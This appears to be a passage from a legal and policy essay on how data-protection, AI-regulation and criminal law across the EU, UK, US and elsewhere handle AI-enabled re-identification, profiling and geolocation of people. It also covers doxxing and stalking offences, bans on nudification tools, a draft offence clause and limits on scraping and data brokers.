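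In 2024, the Court of Justice held in *OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P) that a researcher was identifiable from a press release that did not name her. The release, issued by the EU's anti-fraud office, mentioned her gender, nationality, father's occupation and grant size, and a journalist worked out who she was. The Court disagreed with the lower court because readers could combine these details with information online without disproportionate effort.

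If identification keeps getting cheaper, very little information about individuals will remain anonymous. Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that data-protection law could become impossible to comply with as its scope grew. Her warning is a reason to lighten some duties when the risk is low, but it is a poor reason to call data anonymous when a stranger can identify the people in it at little cost.

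### What EDPS v SRB changed

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each name with a random code that only the SRB could link back to the name. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

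The EDPS argued that the comments were personal data for Deloitte too, stressing in its pleading (EDPS, 2025) that the legal test covers means that could be used by the controller "or by another person". The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the idea that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone who holds them. According to its press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymisation can prevent others from identifying someone, so that the data are not personal for them. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the duty to inform depends on whether the controller could identify them when it collected the data.

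Lawyers call this a relative approach, as Chiara (2025) does in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. It limits the argument from cheap re-identification, because a cheaper tool makes data personal only for holders who have, or can reasonably get, everything they need to identify someone.

However, the Court attached two conditions. Deloitte must be unable to undo the SRB's protections, and those protections must actually stop it from identifying people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, notes that this other information includes public information. She also reads the judgment as requiring anyone who claims that data are anonymous to show that they are.

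Suppose a hospital removes the names from patient interviews and lets a statistician analyse them on a locked computer without internet access. The interviews may well be anonymous for the statistician. But if the hospital posts them online, some recipients will have a language model and a search engine. The Court held that if recipients may have reasonable means of identification, the people concerned are identifiable "as regards both that transfer and any subsequent processing". The hospital therefore can't avoid the GDPR by leaving the identification to others.

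Small open-weight models make the relative approach less useful to companies, because the approach matters most when some holders have tools that others lack. Once anyone with a gaming graphics card can extract clues from text, holders differ mostly in whether they have a list of names, whether they can search the web and whether someone else controls their access. The company in Lyon already runs the model, so it can hardly argue that it cannot identify the forum members.

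Under *Breyer*, a ban on re-identification could also weaken data protection. If a legal prohibition makes identification unlikely, personal data could become anonymous and lose the GDPR's other protections. The better reading is that a ban makes data anonymous only if it makes the risk of identification insignificant in practice. A ban might do that for a hospital contractor who is audited, but not for unidentified people with a downloaded file.

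Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for focusing on the intended recipient and ignoring people who might obtain the data without permission. She prefers the British data-protection regulator's "motivated intruder" test, which checks whether a determined person without specialist skills could identify someone. A regulator could update this test by assuming the intruder has a small open-weight model and a search engine.

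She also warns against ending the analysis just because the data don't include a name. A company can charge one account higher prices or deny it a service without learning who owns it. Where the potential harm is serious, she would ask only whether the data distinguish one person from another.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the GDPR, under which information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person. The proposal, part of a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus, would also let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

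The proposal differed from *SRB* on the point that matters most for published data. Under the Commission's explanatory text, passing data to someone able to identify people would make the data personal only for that recipient. The text appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft from May. A publisher that could not identify anyone itself could then have released a dataset outside the GDPR, even if it knew that readers could identify people with a free model.

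EU regulators opposed the new definition of personal data, arguing that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states, negotiating through the Council, removed the new definition early in 2026. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's final negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition.

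The law has therefore not changed as of December 2026. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament should agree its position in February and can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. The new definition could still return. The campaign group noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament in *Ranking* and found that some from the centre-right European People's Party would narrow the scope of privacy protection. In *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), CIPL, a think tank with corporate members, also recommends adding a relative test to the definition.

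The Council of the EU wants a new Article 29a instead of the new definition. The article would repeat the "means reasonably likely" test and have the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, according to the Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) objects that this lets regulators define the limits of their own power. He thinks the law should ask whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone, not whether "someone, somewhere, with some imagined ..." could. His point about the Board's power is fair, but the tool is no longer imaginary because anyone can download one.

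He welcomes a phrase in the May draft's explanatory text under which controllers would consider their "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". If "actual" covers only software that a company has already installed, the company can keep its data anonymous by putting off a free download. If it covers whatever the company could easily obtain, the phrase adds little to the existing test.

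The May draft also adds an exception for special-category data that end up in AI training sets by accident. It would not help the company in Lyon, because it excludes data that users put into prompts and cases where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose. The April note keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, so *SCHUFA* would still apply.

### What the Board asks of model developers

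The Board had already considered AI models in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. It concluded that not every model trained on personal data is anonymous, rejecting some developers' argument that a model contains no personal data because its weights are only numbers. A developer can call such a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract the personal data from the weights or obtain them by asking the model questions.

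The developer has to support such a claim with records of how it chose and filtered the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model withstood attempts to extract training data. The Board expects stronger evidence for a model that the public can use, such as an open-weight model, than for one that only a company's employees can use.

The Board also accepted that legitimate interests can justify training or using a model, if the developer or user meets the usual conditions. A company that uses someone else's model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully, so the company in Lyon would have to look into how the model it downloaded was trained.

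None of this deals with what the model infers about the woman on the forum. The Irish regulator asked mainly about training and the legal status of the finished model, and the Board expressly excluded special categories of data and automated decisions, including profiling, from its analysis. Its test for anonymity concerns memorisation, so a model could pass it and still infer from test strips that a stranger has diabetes.

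### California

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws from other information "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting traits such as preferences, behaviour or abilities.

In March 2022 the state's Attorney General concluded in Opinion 20-303 that people could demand to see inferences a business had generated internally, if the business drew them from information the statute lists and used them to build a profile. A business that refuses because of trade secrets has to prove that disclosure would reveal them. The Attorney General also thought that a business must disclose inferences drawn from public records, even though it need not disclose the records. The opinion carries weight with courts but does not bind them.

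The Act excludes "publicly available" information, which used to mean government records. An amendment that took effect in 2023 added information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public, which describes most open forum posts. By the Attorney General's reasoning, an inference from those posts would still be personal information, although the posts are not. A company could argue that the amendment was meant to exempt both the posts and the inferences, and no court seems to have decided the question.

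Even on the generous reading, people in California have less protection than people in the EU. The Act contains no general ban on inferring health without consent. The right to delete covers information a business collected from the consumer, not information it inferred. The special protection for "precise geolocation" applies to data derived from a device that locate someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). A model that recognises the street in a photo derives the location from the picture's content, so its inference may fall outside that protection, however accurate it is.

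The Act also applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households for sale or sharing, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The GDPR would cover a five-person start-up that profiles 20,000 people for its own use, but the Act would not.

A further amendment, in force since January 2025, confirms that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. Like the European Board's opinion, it deals with what a model contains.

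### What US federal law leaves open

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and its sector-specific laws mostly do not cover inferences about people. The health-privacy law HIPAA, for example, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not to a marketing company that guesses someone's illness from forum posts.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply if the company sold its list for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. The company would then have to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and let people dispute errors. The Act would not impose these duties if the company sold the list only for advertising, or if an employer made the inferences itself.

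The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it accused the location-data company Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views. The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the Commission's argument. It also involved phone-location data that people had not knowingly published, so it is unclear how far the argument extends to public posts. Because the Commission regulates commercial practices, it has little power over a private individual who profiles a neighbour.

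### Private individuals

The GDPR has a similar gap. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, everyone with an address book would be a data controller.

The EU Court of Justice has read the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (C-101/01), a Swedish church volunteer had posted details about her colleagues on a web page, including one's foot injury. The Court held in 2003 that publishing to the whole internet was not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (C-212/13), a man whose family had suffered attacks installed a camera that filmed his house and the street. He lost the exemption because he was recording a public space.

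The household exemption does not cover a hospital manager who identifies an anonymous nurse for his employer, even if he runs the model on his own computer. Nor does it cover someone who posts a stranger's inferred address online. It is harder to say whether it covers a man who feeds his former partner's public posts into a small model and keeps the results to himself. He could argue that he has only read what she published and drawn his own conclusions. She could answer that systematically monitoring another person is directed outwards, like the home security camera in *Ryneš* that filmed a public street. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether a public forum resembles a public street.

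Winning that argument would help her only a little, and stalking law fits the man's conduct better. He would become a controller with a duty to tell her within a month that he was profiling her, but he would ignore that duty, and a regulator would have to find out what was on his computer to enforce it.

The GDPR exempts people who process data for personal activities, but under Recital 18 it still applies to those who provide the means of doing so. A website that works out where uploaded photos were taken therefore has duties even if the person uploading them does not. But this depends on the website handling the photos. If the same person runs a downloaded model instead, the developer does not handle the photos, and there may be no controller with duties under the GDPR.

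### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued that European law gave people too little protection against inferences about them. They cited *YS* and the Court's view that data-protection law is not meant to ensure good decisions. People could often see and correct the data they had supplied, but had little power over the conclusions companies drew.

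The proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and that companies use for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to show why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the data and method are statistically reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge the inference as unreasonable.

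The company in Lyon would probably fail to meet the proposed standard before the reliability of its inferences was considered, because complaints about test strips on a cookery forum are a poor basis for setting insurance premiums. The proposal's main strength is that it can rule out an inference however accurate it is. If accuracy were the only requirement, the company could comply by building a better model, even though an accurate guess about a hidden illness can do more damage than a wrong one.

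The need for a new right has shrunk since 2019. *OT* and *Meta* brought inferred traits under Article 9, *SCHUFA* extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthened the right to an explanation. The proposed right would now add the most protection for inferences outside the special categories, such as income or a home city, and for decisions that a human formally makes.

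It also leaves regulators and judges to define "reasonable" and "acceptable", and companies would struggle to predict those definitions. In the United States, it could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records about doctors' prescribing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech.

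A right to challenge an inference is useful only to someone who knows about the inference. Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that laws built on individual control work poorly against inference, because companies use data about many other people to draw conclusions about one. The forum member can't tell from her own posts what a model has learned about test strips from everyone else's. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would partly address this by requiring the company to justify its inferences in advance, but a regulator would still have to check the justification. And if Europe added the right to the GDPR without changing the household exemption, a person profiling a neighbour for purely private reasons would not have to justify it.

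## Banning particular uses and purpose-built tools

Legislators have written three kinds of rule that apply regardless of model size. Some ban practices that organisations carry out with AI, some punish a person for what they do to someone else, and some ban making or supplying a tool for a harmful purpose. A criminal offence can apply to private individuals whom data-protection law exempts, whatever tool they used.

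### AI practices that the EU bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain AI practices regardless of the model's size. The three bans most relevant to identifying and profiling people have applied since February 2025.

The first ban covers AI systems that build or expand facial-recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV. This limits the supply of large galleries, which a downloaded face-recognition network needs to name a stranger. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices interpret "untargeted" as collecting as many faces as possible without focusing on particular people or groups. Someone who gathers photos of one school's pupils is focusing on a particular group, so the ban probably doesn't cover small galleries like this, where face recognition works best.

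The Act also bans biometric categorisation systems that "deduce or infer" a person's race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health. Biometric data are produced by technically processing someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. A company therefore can't use a model on people's profile pictures to guess how they vote. This ban doesn't stop it from making the same guess from their posts, because the content of a post is not biometric data. The guidelines draw that distinction for a related ban on inferring emotions at work, where they treat how someone types as biometric but not what they write.

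The ban on crime prediction covers assessing someone's risk of committing an offence "based solely" on profiling them or on their personality traits. A police force can't score residents' risk from their social-media posts alone, but it can use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to the guidelines, the ban can also cover private companies that make such predictions on behalf of the police or because the law requires them to, such as a bank screening customers for money laundering.

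### What those bans leave out

A service that unmasks forum accounts or works out where photos were taken does not build a database of faces, categorise people by biometric data or predict crimes. A company could therefore operate one on a large scale without breaching Article 5 of the EU AI Act, though it would still have to comply with data-protection law.

Adding both services to the list would help less than it seems to. The Act's rules on using AI apply to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The rules therefore generally do not cover a man who uses a model on his own computer to search for his former partner. A new ban would be more useful against an employer trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint, or against a company selling either service.

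Article 5 also applies to systems with open-source licences, which the Act exempts from many of its other rules. However, supplying a system counts as placing it on the market only if done "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who uploads a finished unmasking tool for free could argue that the ban on supply doesn't apply.

### What the high-risk list adds

The AI Act permits other sensitive uses if providers manage the risks, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. These high-risk uses, listed in Annex III, include identifying people remotely by their biometric data, monitoring workers, pricing life and health insurance, and profiling people during police investigations. Providers of some listed systems can avoid these duties by showing that the system poses little risk, but not if it profiles people.

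An insurer that used AI to set health premiums from inferred illnesses, such as the diabetes a marketing company inferred from the forum posts of the woman in Grenoble, would be using a high-risk system. Software sold to employers for linking anonymous complaints to staff would probably also be high-risk, as a tool for monitoring workers. The list of high-risk uses has no general entry for locating photos or unmasking accounts. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on what its provider intends it to do, so a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk merely because someone could use it to price insurance.

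None of these duties applies yet. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems.

### Re-identification offences

Section 171 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to "knowingly or recklessly" re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller that de-identified them. Using data that someone else has illegally re-identified is a separate offence. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, Parliament acted on a recommendation by Dame Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian for health and care. The maximum penalty is a fine.

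The prosecution does not have to show that the defendant wanted to hurt anyone. The Act's defences, which the defendant has to prove, include preventing crime, acting in the public interest, reasonably believing that the person concerned would have consented, and re-identifying someone for journalism that the defendant reasonably believed was in the public interest.

Security researchers have their own defence if they meet the "effectiveness testing conditions" in section 172 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They must be testing how well the data were de-identified, without intending to cause damage or distress, and must reasonably believe that the test is in the public interest. They must also notify the controller or the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible. A British researcher who repeated Tianshi Li's experiment on Anthropic's published interviews would normally have that long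 to report each person she identified.

The offence fits redacted interviews and hospital records much better than pseudonymous accounts. It requires a controller to have processed the data so that they no longer point to a specific person "without more". A nurse who opens a forum account under an invented name hides her identity herself. A prosecutor could argue that the forum's operator de-identified her posts by publishing them without the email address it holds, but this would stretch the wording. A holiday photo that someone posts under their own name is not de-identified data, so working out where they took it is not an offence under section 171.

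The public record appears to contain one prosecution under section 171 and no reported conviction. The data-protection blog post *High Court* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020) describes a father who asked the London Borough of Lambeth for his family's file. The council sent it with redactions that he could remove electronically, and he found out who had reported concerns about his child's care. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, then prosecuted him. During debates on the bill, members of Parliament had seemed more worried about hackers and fraudsters searching large datasets.

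The council also sued the father. The blog's follow-up, *High Court* (2021), reports that his sister had raised the concerns and that the judge found the father had breached confidence. The judgment contained no update on the criminal case. For comparison, a freedom-of-information response from the ICO refers to six prosecutions under section 170, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the controller's consent. The only known prosecution under section 171 is poor evidence that the section deters anyone, and it involved a council's redaction mistake rather than a model.

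Singapore has had a similar offence since February 2021, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine of S$5,000 or both. It applies to anyone who re-identifies anonymised information held by an organisation or public agency while knowing that they aren't authorised to, or being reckless about whether they are. Like section 171, it protects datasets better than it protects people who choose their own pseudonyms.

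Australia's unsuccessful 2016 bill shows how such an offence can threaten the people who find weaknesses in published data. Researchers at the University of Melbourne had found that they could decrypt the codes for doctors in medical billing records published by the government. The government withdrew the data and introduced a bill that would have made re-identifying datasets released by federal agencies punishable by up to two years in prison. The offence would have applied from the day after the government announced it, before Parliament had seen the bill. Many universities fell outside the bill because state law governs them, but independent researchers would have needed an exemption from a minister.

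The bill lapsed in 2019. By then, the Melbourne team had shown that it could also re-identify patients in the same dataset. In 2023 a government review of Australian privacy law proposed consulting on a narrower offence, for people who intend to harm someone or gain an illegitimate benefit. Most researchers would fall outside that offence, so they would not have to prove a defence.

### Doxxing and stalking laws

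Doxxing usually means publishing someone's address or other identifying details so that people can harass them. The Dutch offence, in force since January 2024, can apply before anything is published, because it covers obtaining identifying data as well as spreading or providing it. Under Article 285d of the Criminal Code, the person must intend to frighten the victim, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder them in their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or longer if the victim works in certain professions, such as journalism or the judiciary.

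Prosecutors in the Netherlands could charge a man who infers a woman's address from her photos even before he goes there, if they can prove what he was planning. A court would also have to accept that inferring an address counts as obtaining it, which seems likely because he ends up with the same information.

Australia's offence, in force since December 2024, applies to anyone who uses a phone or internet service to publish or distribute personal data in a way that reasonable people would regard as menacing or harassing. The maximum sentence is six years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the publisher wanted to frighten anyone, which makes the law easier to use against someone who posts an address for an angry crowd. Because the offence requires publication or distribution, it doesn't apply to a stalker who keeps the address to himself.

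Stalking laws can cover a man who repeatedly feeds a woman's posts into a model. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists monitoring someone's use of the internet and spying on them as examples of stalking. The offence requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two occasions, that amounts to harassment. This could be hard to show if the woman never learns what he has been doing.

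EU Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women requires member states to criminalise cyberstalking by June 2027. The offence covers repeatedly or continuously using technology to track someone's movements and activities without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It would cover a man who runs each of his former partner's new photos through a geolocation model, but not one who locates a single photo.

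American prosecutors have already brought a cyberstalking case against a Massachusetts man who used AI. He sent strangers to a professor's home, but he already had her address, so the case did not test whether cyberstalking law covers an address inferred by AI.

### Tools made for abuse

In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying something "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes "information in electronic form", so a file of model weights can qualify. The government's legislation website lists the section as prospective, so it may not yet be in force.

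Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, covers "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. It applies to anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool that a reasonable person would think, in all the circumstances, was "for use as" such a generator. The maximum sentence is three years. A supplier has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person pictured.

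Section 99 does not make it an offence to possess a nudification tool, though using one is often an offence. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* dates the separate offences concerning intimate images to 6 February 2026. There has been little time to prosecute suppliers, since the Home Office only published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which introduces its guidance for police, in October.

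A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool does not commit the supply offence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out. A site such as Hugging Face would therefore have a reason to act on reports, but would not have to inspect every upload in advance.

The EU added its own ban to Article 5 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended for making such material, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

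The AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Someone can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals for very little money, and it is unclear whether this counts as a significant technical modification under the test. If it does, a provider that publishes a model with ordinary refusals has a good defence; otherwise, the provider needs safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. The regulation's explanatory text adds that what a provider must do about later misuse depends on how it distributed the system, and mentions open-source releases.

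### Applying the same approach to geolocation

Legislators saw almost nothing to lose in banning nudification apps. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated the law, said in the European Parliament press release *AI Act* that the apps' purpose was to humiliate, degrade and objectify people. The law leaves room for the few legitimate uses, such as medical images or pictures made with consent. A geolocation model has many more legitimate uses, including investigating atrocities and searching for missing people.

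The harm from a nudification tool is also visible in its output. A company can check whether its system is about to produce a naked picture of a real person and block it unless that person has consented. The harm from a geolocation tool depends on who is using it. The answer "Roundhay, Leeds" is harmless when given to a journalist checking a video but dangerous when given to a violent man looking for his former wife, and a filter that checks only the photo and the answer cannot distinguish between the two users.

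The EU's test of foreseeable outcomes would be far too broad for geolocation, because locating photos is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of almost any capable vision-language model. Providers of all such models would need safeguards, and no known safeguard would stop an open-weight model from locating photos once someone fine-tuned it and gave it web search.

A workable ban would have to be limited to tools made or sold for finding people without their consent. American wiretap law similarly prohibits selling or advertising a device if the seller has reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, a phone-monitoring app marketed to people who suspected their partners of cheating, pleaded guilty under that law and was fined $500,000.

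Such a rule would allow someone to publish GeoVista as a research model but not to put the same weights into an app called "Find her street from one selfie". The seller might rename the app "Holiday Memories", so a court would also have to look at its design. A tourist sorting old pictures doesn't need an app that follows a named woman's accounts, locates each new photo and sends an alert when she is somewhere new.

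A ban on purpose-built tools should not copy the wording of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which covers supplying a tool that the supplier intends for hacking or believes is "likely to be used" for it. Anyone who publishes a good geolocation model must expect at least one user to be a stalker, so the same wording could make ordinary research risky.

Possession of a model would be an even worse test, because a stalker and a reporter may have the same model file on their computers. Banning purpose-built tools could remove convenient apps from stores and search advertising, which would help against attackers with little skill or patience. It would not stop someone from downloading a general-purpose model and asking it where a photo was taken.

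### A draft clause

An offence based on what a person is trying to do would avoid some of these problems. A legislature could start with this draft:

1. A person must not try to identify someone from information that does not name them, or to find out where someone lives, works or regularly goes, for the purpose of threatening, harassing, injuring, defrauding or unlawfully retaliating against anyone.
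2. A person must not disclose the result of trying to identify or locate someone, without that person's consent, if they know of a serious risk that the disclosure will lead to one of those harms. This does not apply if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.
3. If a court has ordered a person not to contact or approach someone, they must not try to locate that person or find their pseudonymous accounts, whatever the purpose, except through a court or lawyer.
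4. These rules apply whatever method the person uses, and whether or not the result is correct.

The table compares how this draft and two existing laws would probably treat four people.

| Person | Offence under UK section 171? | Offence under Dutch doxxing law? | Offence under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalker unmasks his former partner's forum account | Probably not | Yes, if he aims to frighten or seriously bother her | Yes, if he aims to harass her or is under a court order |
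| A journalist names the official behind an anonymous smear campaign | Probably not | No | No, if she reasonably believes this is in the public interest |
| A security researcher identifies patients in a published hospital dataset and tells the hospital | Yes, unless he proves the testing defence | No | No |
| A bank links several accounts in false names to one fraudster | Probably not | No | No |

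The stalker may claim he was only curious. His messages to the woman, or requests saved by the model's software, might disprove this, but often there will be no such evidence. The rule about court orders avoids this problem, but only where a judge has already decided he is a danger to her. Legislators could make the search an offence whenever a reasonable person would expect it to alarm her, but that might also cover someone who looks up an old friend.

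To protect journalists, the draft says "for the purpose of" instead of "intending". English courts can treat a person as intending a result that she knows is virtually certain, even if she doesn't want it. A journalist who exposes an official knows that it will distress him, so a ban on re-identification with intent to cause distress could make her a criminal. Under the draft, her main concern would be the risk that readers will threaten him. Section 171 requires her to prove that she reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. She should only have to give some evidence of this, and the prosecution should then have to disprove it.

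The public-interest exception would not protect everyone who calls themselves a journalist. After Grok invented a face for a masked immigration officer, people attached names to it. Anyone who posted a name without checking it, knowing that users were threatening the officer, would struggle to show that their belief was reasonable. The draft would apply even though the named men had nothing to do with the shooting.

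The security researcher commits no offence because he has no harmful purpose and tells only the hospital. But patients lose one benefit of section 171, which is that it encourages researchers to report a weakness within 72 hours. A legislature could keep the 72-hour reporting duty as a civil rule, so that a researcher who reported late would not risk a criminal record.

The draft's narrow list of harms leaves the bank free to re-identify a fraudster in order to close the account. A broader ban on re-identifying people to put them at a disadvantage would prohibit this. The narrow list also doesn't protect an innocent customer whom the bank wrongly links to the fraud, but she can use her rights under data-protection law to correct the record and, in many cases, to challenge an automated decision.

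The hardest case may be a hospital manager who wants to identify a nurse who complained online. The draft covers him if he plans to punish her for a complaint that whistleblowing law protects, because the retaliation would be unlawful. The draft does not protect her if she was merely rude about her employer and the law lets the hospital dismiss her for it. Removing the word "unlawfully" would protect her, but it could also stop the hospital from finding and disciplining an employee who posted patients' records under a false name.

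## Limiting the data that inference needs

Criminal law can punish someone for identifying a stranger, but restricting the data they need may prevent the identification. Linking an anonymous account to a person usually requires a list of named candidates, such as a company's customers, and naming a face requires a set of labelled photos. Large collections of names and faces are easier to regulate than a model that fits on a memory stick, because most of them belong to companies that a regulator can find.

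Restricting the pool of candidate profiles protects people mainly by leaving them out of it. Lermen and colleagues' method found 55% of targets among 89,000 candidates at 90% precision. If an attacker could collect only a random tenth of those profiles, the method might find about 62% of the targets still in the pool, because smaller pools are easier to search. But nine in ten targets would be missing, so the attacker would find at most about 6% of all targets.

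This doesn't help a nurse whose manager already has the staff list. It also does little for a woman whose former partner is studying her photos, since he needs only the photos and a map.

### Limits set by platforms

In a summary of their research, Lermen and colleagues say that restricting data access is the most effective short-term measure. They recommend that platforms limit how fast software can request user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports.

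Suppose a platform lets each account request 1,000 pages of posts a day, and one person's history fills ten pages. An attacker with one account would need 890 days to collect 89,000 histories. With 50 accounts, it would take 18 days, so the limit works only if the platform also detects accounts that act together. If the platform offered the same posts as a single file, an attacker could avoid both measures by downloading it. A stalker with one target needs only ten requests, which no reasonable limit would prevent.

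These restrictions also hinder researchers who study public debate or misinformation. Platforms can partly offset this by giving approved researchers separate access, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to do.

### Rules on scraping

European law treats scraped personal data like any other personal data, even if it was publicly visible. It can also hold a platform responsible for letting the data be scraped. In November 2022 Ireland's data-protection regulator fined Meta €265 million because Facebook's tools for finding contacts had let outsiders collect details of about 533 million users.

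American law gives platforms less help. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that scraping public profiles probably does not break the main federal anti-hacking law. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken its user agreement. But in *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid a company from scraping public pages while logged out. A platform therefore has a stronger claim if visitors must log in to see profiles. Such claims are much less useful against an anonymous individual than against a company with assets and a reputation.

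### California's deletion platform

Data brokers buy and sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from California's privacy agency, notes that this information can include home addresses, precise locations and biometric data. Brokers must register every year and disclose whether they shared data with certain buyers, including developers of generative AI. The agency has found false entries in the register, which cost a broker $200 for each day they remain.

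Since January 2026, Californians have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to send one deletion request to every registered broker. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) reports over 600 active brokers. The platform converts details such as an email address into a scrambled code called a hash. Each broker converts its own records in the same way and looks for identical codes. This keeps the original details private, but a broker that has only someone's old email address won't find a match for the new one. Brokers have had to process requests since 1 August and must delete matching data within 45 days.

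Smalley (2026), in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, reported in November that more than 600,000 people were using DROP, averaging over 200 deletions each. They account for at least 120 million deletions, although they are only about 1.5% of the state's population. Before DROP, a few brokers received most of the deletion requests. According to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, 145 brokers reported receiving none and 130 others reported fewer than 100, while the location company Cuebiq reported processing 26 million in 2024.

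Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on a privacy company's blog, points out that the agency's October figure of nearly 100 million deleted profiles was based on brokers' own reports. An earlier instalment notes that a broker can mark a request "deleted" while keeping any data that the law exempts. In June, The Markup asked volunteers to help check whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026). Looking for people's data after a broker has reported deleting it would provide much better evidence than the brokers' own reports.

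DROP should help most against someone who has a name and wants an address. The Harvard students who identified strangers through smart glasses used a people-search website to get from one to the other. DROP is less useful against re-identification itself, because it does not cover data that companies collect directly from their own users, such as the LinkedIn profiles that Lermen and colleagues matched to forum accounts. According to TechCrunch's *California residents can use new tool*, public documents such as voter records are also exempt. Sweeney used a voter list to put names to hospital records more than 25 years ago.

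A new state law, SB 923, will extend deletion rights from 1 January 2027. At present, a business that isn't a broker can refuse to delete information it got from someone else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that the business will have to delete purchased data too, and may keep a list of people whose data it must not add again. The agency describes the change in terms of purchased data, so it is unclear whether people will be able to have a business delete what it has inferred about them.

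### Federal limits on location and bulk data

The Federal Trade Commission has restricted some location brokers through orders that normally last 20 years but bind only the companies they name. Its order against Gravy Analytics, which became final in January 2025, bans the company from selling or using data that reveal visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and shelters, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The Commission reached a similar settlement with the broker X-Mode in 2024.

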